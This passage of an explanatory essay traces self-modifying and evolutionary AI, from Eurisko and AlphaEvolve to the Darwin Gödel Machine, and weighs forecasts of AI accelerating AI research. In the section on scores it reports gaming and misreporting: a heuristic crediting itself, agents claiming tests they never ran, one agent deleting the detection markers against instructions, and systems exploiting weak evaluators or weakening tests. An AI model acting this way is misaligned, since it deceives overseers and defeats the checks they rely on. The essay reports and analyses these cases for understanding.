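The explanation fits both programs, but it was also based on them. Lenat admitted that his criteria for suitable subjects were circular in this way, and wanted to test them on new subjects. There was already some evidence that good slots were not enough. In 500 hours of work on set theory and number theory, Eurisko considered 1,000 new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, but it discovered no powerful heuristics specific to either field. Lenat later came to think that programs like Eurisko contained too little knowledge, perhaps ten thousand things compared with the billion a six-year-old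 knows. From 1984 he worked on Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand.

### An edit that random mutation almost never makes

A language model gets a lot of such knowledge by learning to predict text, including code that people have written. Programmers also save records of their changes, often with a short note explaining why they made each one. A model trained on these records learns to predict how a person would change a given piece of code for a given reason.

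Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used such a model in place of random mutation. They first tested it on a small program that adds four bits and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. They put up to five bugs into the program, and an editor had to fix all of them in a single change. With five bugs, the change looks something like this:

| | Inputs | Calculation |
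|---|---|---|
| Broken | a, b, c, d | remainder of (p + q + r + s) ÷ 3 |
| Fixed | a, b, c, d | remainder of (a + b + c + d) ÷ 2 |

If a random edit had a one-in-50 chance of making each of the five corrections, and the corrections were independent, it would make all five about once in 312 million tries. Selection couldn't preserve partial repairs if a program had to pass its tests to score anything. In the experiment, random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs grew, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 tries. The language model, with only 300 million weights, did fix all five. Its success rate dropped noticeably only with the fifth bug, which was a wrong divisor rather than a wrong name like the other four.

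This is clear evidence that the model can make several changes that belong together, but weaker evidence that it can invent anything, because this calculation is a standard exercise and the model had probably seen correct versions of it. Simple random mutation is also a weak baseline. *ELMER* (2026) compares a language model's edits with those of a stronger baseline, a hand-designed editor that can adjust parameters, change logical conditions and combine parts of two programs. It also compares edits written in ordinary language with edits written in code, using the same underlying model.

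### Walking machines written in Python

Lehman and colleagues then evolved simulated two-dimensional walkers made of point masses and springs. Each genotype was a Python program that listed the masses and springs and set how the springs moved. The language model's training data included no programs for these walkers, and the researchers gave the model one simple, hand-written example at the start of each run.

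The loop was MAP-Elites, which had also produced the map of gaits for the damaged six-legged robot. Here the grid had 1,728 cells for walkers of different height, width and mass, and each walker's score was the distance it travelled. To change a stored program, the computer sent it to the language model with a note such as "Small change to make_walker function". A run tested about a million changes, and most runs filled a large part of the grid.

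The model made more useful changes when the programming interface let it build walkers with ordinary-looking commands for adding parts than when it had to edit the underlying lists directly. This is close to Lenat and Brown's point, except that the code had to resemble the model's training data instead of the structure of the subject.

Some results also depended on details of the simulation. Programs that began from a circular design scored well, but many of their walkers moved chaotically in ways that seemed to suit only the flat ground they had evolved on. Lehman and colleagues left these out when they used the evolved programs to train other models.

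After the first runs, the researchers trained the editing model further on the changes that MAP-Elites had accepted. More of its edits then produced programs that ran, and the grid ended up with more and better walkers. The selection loop stayed the same, so this gain came from the model. Preliminary tests suggested that further rounds of training would help less and less. The main walker experiments did not test random edits, so they don't show how much better the language model was on this task.

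*Language Model Crossover* (2023) isolated the model's contribution in another way, by varying the model's size. In its method, a model is given several parent programs and writes a new one in a similar style. The researchers ran the same loop on the same kind of walkers with models of three sizes, generating 10,000 outputs with each. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, produced fitter and more varied walkers than the smaller models did, but only about 30% of its offspring were valid.

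A model that can write code is not necessarily good at improving it. *Satori-SWE* (2025) applied a similar loop to repairing software. A model trained in the usual way, on problems and their solutions, had trouble improving an existing repair and needed extra training to do so.

### Rewards and bodies for robots

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, used a language model to write reward programs, the part of robot learning that people find hardest to get right. GPT-4 received the code of a simulated environment and a description of a task, and wrote 16 reward programs. Eureka trained a controller with each one by reinforcement learning. It then gave GPT-4 the best program and a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and prompted it for 16 improved versions.

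After five rounds of this, Eureka's rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, which involved ten different robots. In one demonstration, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. If one term of a reward was so large that the robot ignored the others, for example, GPT-4 could identify that term and correct it directly. An evolutionary algorithm would have received only the controller's low score.

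Removing the summaries of training from Eureka's loop lowered the average score by more than a quarter. With a limit of 32 reward programs in total, writing 16 and then improving the best one worked better than writing all 32 from scratch, so the selection loop added something beyond the model's first guesses. Eureka still needed people to supply a measure of success for each task, though this could be much simpler than a reward that guides learning at every step.

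Researchers have also used language models to propose robot bodies. LASeR (2025) evolved soft robots made of squares in Evolution Gym, the benchmark whose hardest tasks earlier co-design methods had failed to solve. A language model proposed new bodies after being shown earlier ones and their scores, and the system prompted it for different designs when its proposals became repetitive. In Debate2Create, also from 2025, one language model proposes changes to a robot's body, another proposes rewards for training its controller, and the system uses simulation results to choose which combinations to keep. A model's training text may include the fact that long legs help on rough ground, but it contains much less about grids of soft squares than about Python. These systems also still have to train controllers to find out whether a body works.

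### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which applies the same kind of loop to much larger programs. A person marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies another program, the evaluator, that scores the result. The system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent and several other good programs from an archive that keeps a variety of solutions.
2. It shows them, with their scores, to one of two Gemini language models, a fast one or a slower and more capable one.
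3. The model proposes specific changes to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and promising ones go into the archive.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 7 multiplications instead of 8 for two-by-two grids, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for four-by-four grids. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

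AlphaEvolve also improved software that Google uses. A new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster by changing how the calculation was divided up on the chips, which cut the total training time by 1%. It therefore slightly sped up the training of the models it depended on, without changing what they learned.

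AlphaEvolve typically needed thousands of samples from its language models, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, had used millions. But testing each program could take hours on specialised processors, so the total computation depended heavily on the evaluator.

The team removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on two mathematical problems. Performance fell when they always gave the model the original program instead of evolved ones, removed background information from the prompt, or used only a small language model. Both the language model and the evolutionary loop therefore mattered, but two problems are too few to show which matters more in general, and a computer could score both exactly.

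### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in the same month, improves a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

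The process starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each round, the computer picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A language model reads records of tasks the parent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code, and the copy tries a set of programming tasks. A copy that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

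After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Changes to the agents included better tools for viewing and editing files, and some agents made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

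The researchers also ran two reduced versions on SWE-bench:

| Version | Best score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
| Full system | 50% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest agent | 23% |

In the version shown in the second row from the bottom, the agents improved but the agent editing them stayed the same. This version gained 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is evidence that better agents also made better edits, although runs this expensive are hard to repeat often enough to rule out luck. The archive seems to have mattered more. Without it, the search can't return to an earlier agent after a harmful change, so that change affects every later agent. None of these versions replaced the language model's edits with random ones, but random edits would probably have broken nearly every agent.

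The underlying model stayed the same during each run, and changing it can have an even bigger effect. By the end of 2025, newer models solved more than 70% of a standard set of SWE-bench tasks with a simple agent of about 100 lines of code. That set was larger than the one the Darwin Gödel Machine used, so the scores are not exactly comparable.

Later systems changed how the search chooses parents and how much of itself an agent can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, is based on the finding that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will become. It therefore rates agents by how well their descendants have done so far. This selects for evolvability, which evolutionary roboticists had mostly only been able to measure.

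*Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), lets an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to change its own program. The earlier Darwin Gödel Machine relied on better programmers also being better at editing their own programs, but an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers does not gain the same editing skill. The new system worked on paper reviewing, grading mathematics and writing rewards for a simulated robot, as well as on programming. The agents' changes included adding a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance, and some of these changes also helped on other tasks. Lenat had hoped for roughly this when he made Eurisko's control code editable, but that had only produced bugs.

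These systems all change themselves in some sense, but they change different things:

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers of Lehman and colleagues | the walker programs, and the editing model's weights in one extra round of training | the simulator, the score and the grid |
| Eureka | the reward program | the language model, the learning algorithm and the measure of success |
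| AlphaEvolve | marked parts of a program, and some of the wording of prompts | the language models during a run, and the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools, prompts and way of working | the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents |
| *Hyperagents* | all of the agent's code, including its procedure for making changes | the language model, and in the main experiments the tests and the choice of parents |

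### When the changes reach the score

Evolved robots often exploited a badly written score but could not rewrite it, whereas a program that edits programs sometimes can. One of Eurisko's first new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible value because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. The heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

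The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem more than 40 years later. Some agents reported that they had run tests when they hadn't, so the researchers set the system to reduce these false reports, using special markers in the agents' records to detect them. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, despite instructions not to, and the false reports continued. The researchers could trace what had happened because the system recorded every change.

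A fixed evaluator can still contain mistakes. When mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025, they found that it was very good at exploiting weak checks. For example, if an evaluator tolerated small rounding errors, the system might place many points in almost the same spot and get credit for an arrangement that broke the rules. The mathematicians responded with exact arithmetic or stricter scoring. This is possible when a problem has precise rules, but it is much harder to write an exact check for whether a robot has cleared a table properly.

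## What the record implies for self-modifying AI: the argument, premise by premise

Evolved robots and programs that edit programs improve through much the same loop, and a sceptic about self-modifying AI can build an argument on this likeness:

1. Evolved robots did well on narrow tasks and stalled on general ones.
2. The cause was search by trial, error and selection.
3. Self-modifying AI must improve by the same kind of search.
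4. So its gains will be slow and narrow.

### Whether evolution really stalled

The record supports premise 1 quite well. Evolved controllers for real robots stayed small and mostly did simple tasks, and the robots that now tie bows and handle unfamiliar objects use learned controllers.

Most of the classic runs, though, used one workstation or one robot, and nobody has given an evolutionary algorithm the data, money and processors that went into models like RT-2. Natural evolution also works by blind variation and selection, and it produced animals that cope with new places and objects. So the record shows only that evolution stalled on the budgets researchers had. A sceptic can limit the premise to those budgets, but then has to consider that AI companies have far larger ones.

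### Two meanings of trial and error

The bug-repair test by Lehman and colleagues is the clearest support for premise 2. It compared random mutation with a language model as the source of changes, with everything else held the same, and random mutation did far worse.

But evolved robots had other problems, such as misleading simulators and badly chosen fitness scores. Walking robots trained by reinforcement learning also learn by trial and error, and they got much further. Robots that follow instructions depend heavily on pretraining and human demonstrations, which evolved robots never had. The search method probably explains part of why evolutionary robotics stalled, and the lack of prior knowledge may explain at least as much.

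The phrase "trial, error and selection" is also ambiguous, and the sceptic needs a single meaning that makes premises 2 and 3 both true. It can mean that the changes are blind, or only that someone has to test each change to see whether it helped. If it means blind changes, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 then requires a self-modifying AI to change itself blindly. If it means testing, premise 3 is plausible but premise 2 isn't, because engineers and learning algorithms also test changes and have produced more general robots.

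### How AI systems look for improvements

AI research depends on testing because nobody can yet calculate how a new training method will affect a finished model. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has to test its changes.

People are in the same position. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the most active contributors, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. They had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

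METR then had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 found a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 found one of about 1.5%. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people needed 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

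The gains were small and noisy, as a sceptic would expect. But the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, even if many weren't very original. Random edits to such a finely tuned program would hardly ever be usable. AI companies have since released much stronger models.

Some of those models have contributed ideas to their successors. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said the ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers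 on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

Premise 3 is therefore false of current systems if it means that they search blindly, but it holds for now if it means only that changes need testing. On the second reading, the argument that gains will be slow and narrow has to rest on how many resources the tests take and how good they are.

### Yudkowsky: a blind process sets no speed limit

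Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for the opposite conclusion long before these systems existed. In his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he calculated that a mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000. A further mutation that helps only in combination with the first can't start to spread until the first is common, whereas an engineer who sees that two parts are useful together can add both at once.

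Yudkowsky concluded that evolution is slow because it is blind, so we can infer little from its pace about how fast a designer that understands its changes could work. Turing had made a similar point in 1950 about an experimenter educating a machine. In *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), Yudkowsky added that natural selection built brains, but brains did not improve natural selection in return. People have greatly improved their tools and knowledge, but with much the same brains. An AI that improves its own design would also be improving the system that makes the next improvement.

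In his longer paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky considered how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He treated this as an open question, but thought the growth of the human brain suggested that the returns don't fall off steeply.

This is a good answer to the argument that AI will progress slowly because evolution did. The comparison between mutation and gradients also weakens that argument. But we can't infer how fast AI will progress from the absence of one limit on its speed.

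The condition about understanding also matters a great deal. An agent that edits its own tools can read the code and often see what a change will do, but the effects of changing how a model learns are harder to work out. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes training on a huge body of data as simpler but less interpretable than designing a system from scratch.

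### Hanson: many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Without defending evolution, he objected that progress mostly comes from a great many small innovations, made by people in different places who copy and trade with one another. In his view, a single self-improving project would have to outdo everyone else's combined improvements, and the big general insights that would let it do so are rare. Hanson also admired Lenat's turn from Eurisko to Cyc, because he thought a mind's abilities depend more on how much it knows than on a clever design.

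The speedrun fits this picture, since its 33-fold gain came in 82 steps averaging about 4.4% each. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found more support when they combined each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collection of text. Better data, gathered more broadly and filtered better, had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were small, with at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and used fairly easy tests.

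However, small innovations don't have to be spread across an economy. One company can run thousands of agents, collect what they find and keep it secret. According to Infobae, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day by October 2026, 11 times as many as in May. Hanson seems to have been right that most gains are small, but it's much less clear that they will stay spread across many companies.

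A made-up example shows what the two of them disagree about. Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of processors, and each doubling of its software's quality doubles how much research it does. The first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long the next doublings take, depending on how much harder each is than the one before.

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
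|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the example stops it, such as a shortage of processors. In the bottom row, progress fades even though the AI understands exactly what it is doing. Whether changes are blind or informed affects how long the first doubling takes, but the long-run pattern depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

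### The obstacles that carry over

Of the obstacles evolutionary robotics faced, blind variation is reduced most when a capable model proposes the changes. Several of the others have counterparts in AI research.

Trials are still slow. The LessWrong user gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). At that rate, a company can complete only three or four a year if each builds on the last. More processors allow more runs at once, but they don't let anyone learn from a run before it ends. Better proposals make each run more useful, much as the statistical model did for the damaged six-legged robot.

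Researchers avoid some of this cost by testing ideas on small models, but this brings back the gap between test conditions and real use. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example involving mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network at a time. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A small, noisy trial could easily miss such an improvement, just as a crude simulator can rank robots in the wrong order. Based on a guess about how companies measure their progress, Davidson thinks the effect slows self-improvement only a little, but he would like them to publish the data that would settle the question.

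A system can still raise its score without getting closer to the goal. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests, for example, can do so by weakening the tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that flawed rewards can lead agents to chase scores. A more capable proposer may make this worse because it is better at finding loopholes, such as the rounding errors AlphaEvolve found.

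The parts of an AI system also depend on one another. Researchers tune the size of a network's learning steps to its design, so a better design may at first perform worse than the old one because it is still using the old one's settings. A new robot body had the same problem with its parent's controller. An informed proposer has an advantage here because it can change the design and the settings together. It still needs extra trials to find the best settings, and a company that skips them may reject a good design.

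### What companies measured in late 2026

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring jobs, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

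These figures measure how often agents finish the tasks researchers choose to give them. The company acknowledged that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that more activity doesn't by itself mean that science is moving faster.

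Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) points out that tasks that resist automation can also limit how much faster the whole job gets. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest goes at the same speed as before, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

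METR looked for an overall effect by examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

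This is the strongest evidence against expecting slow gains, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be directly relevant to the obstacles inherited from robotics.

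### A sharp bend in one curve

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provided a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

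*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores, leaving out the one for an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

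The curve doesn't show what caused the bend. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. gw argues that the simplest explanation is two years of human research arriving at once, along with computing power the company had not yet used for pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but notes that the test set was small.

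Anthropic published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which explains that loss is an incomplete measure because it covers only the first stage of training and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
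|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The top three had almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but wasn't the most capable. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. That counts against the idea that progress came simply from bigger computers, but it doesn't show whether people or AI found the algorithms.

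The measures also disagree on when progress sped up. OpenAI's loss had broken from its earlier trend while two capability indices had not. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's estimate for Anthropic found a faster rise on a capability index, but Mowshowitz points out that the case for it depends on including models the company hadn't released.

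### Whether the gains are narrow

Pretraining is a problem for the "narrow" half of premise 4. Khepera's corridor score produced a robot that could only drive around. Language models are also trained on a single score, how well they predict text, yet as that score improved, they also got better at conversation, programming and mathematics. A self-modifying AI that lowered its successor's loss would probably improve many of the successor's abilities at once.

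Later training may spread its benefits less evenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and are trained heavily with reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts to produce working code and no outside tools, and training had not focused on such conditions. This resembles the old pattern in which robots improved at whatever the trials rewarded, though the fourth measure kept rising steadily rather than stalling.

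### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses evidence like this to forecast dates. In an August 2026 update, the group described a model built around the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's original version used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive.

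The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November brought the forecasts much closer. All its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a lot. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast therefore does not independently confirm that research is speeding up, and it depends on the speed-up continuing.

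The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. He compared the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If Naam is right, the gap between benchmarks and real work is already slowing AI research. His comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the speed-up, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail.
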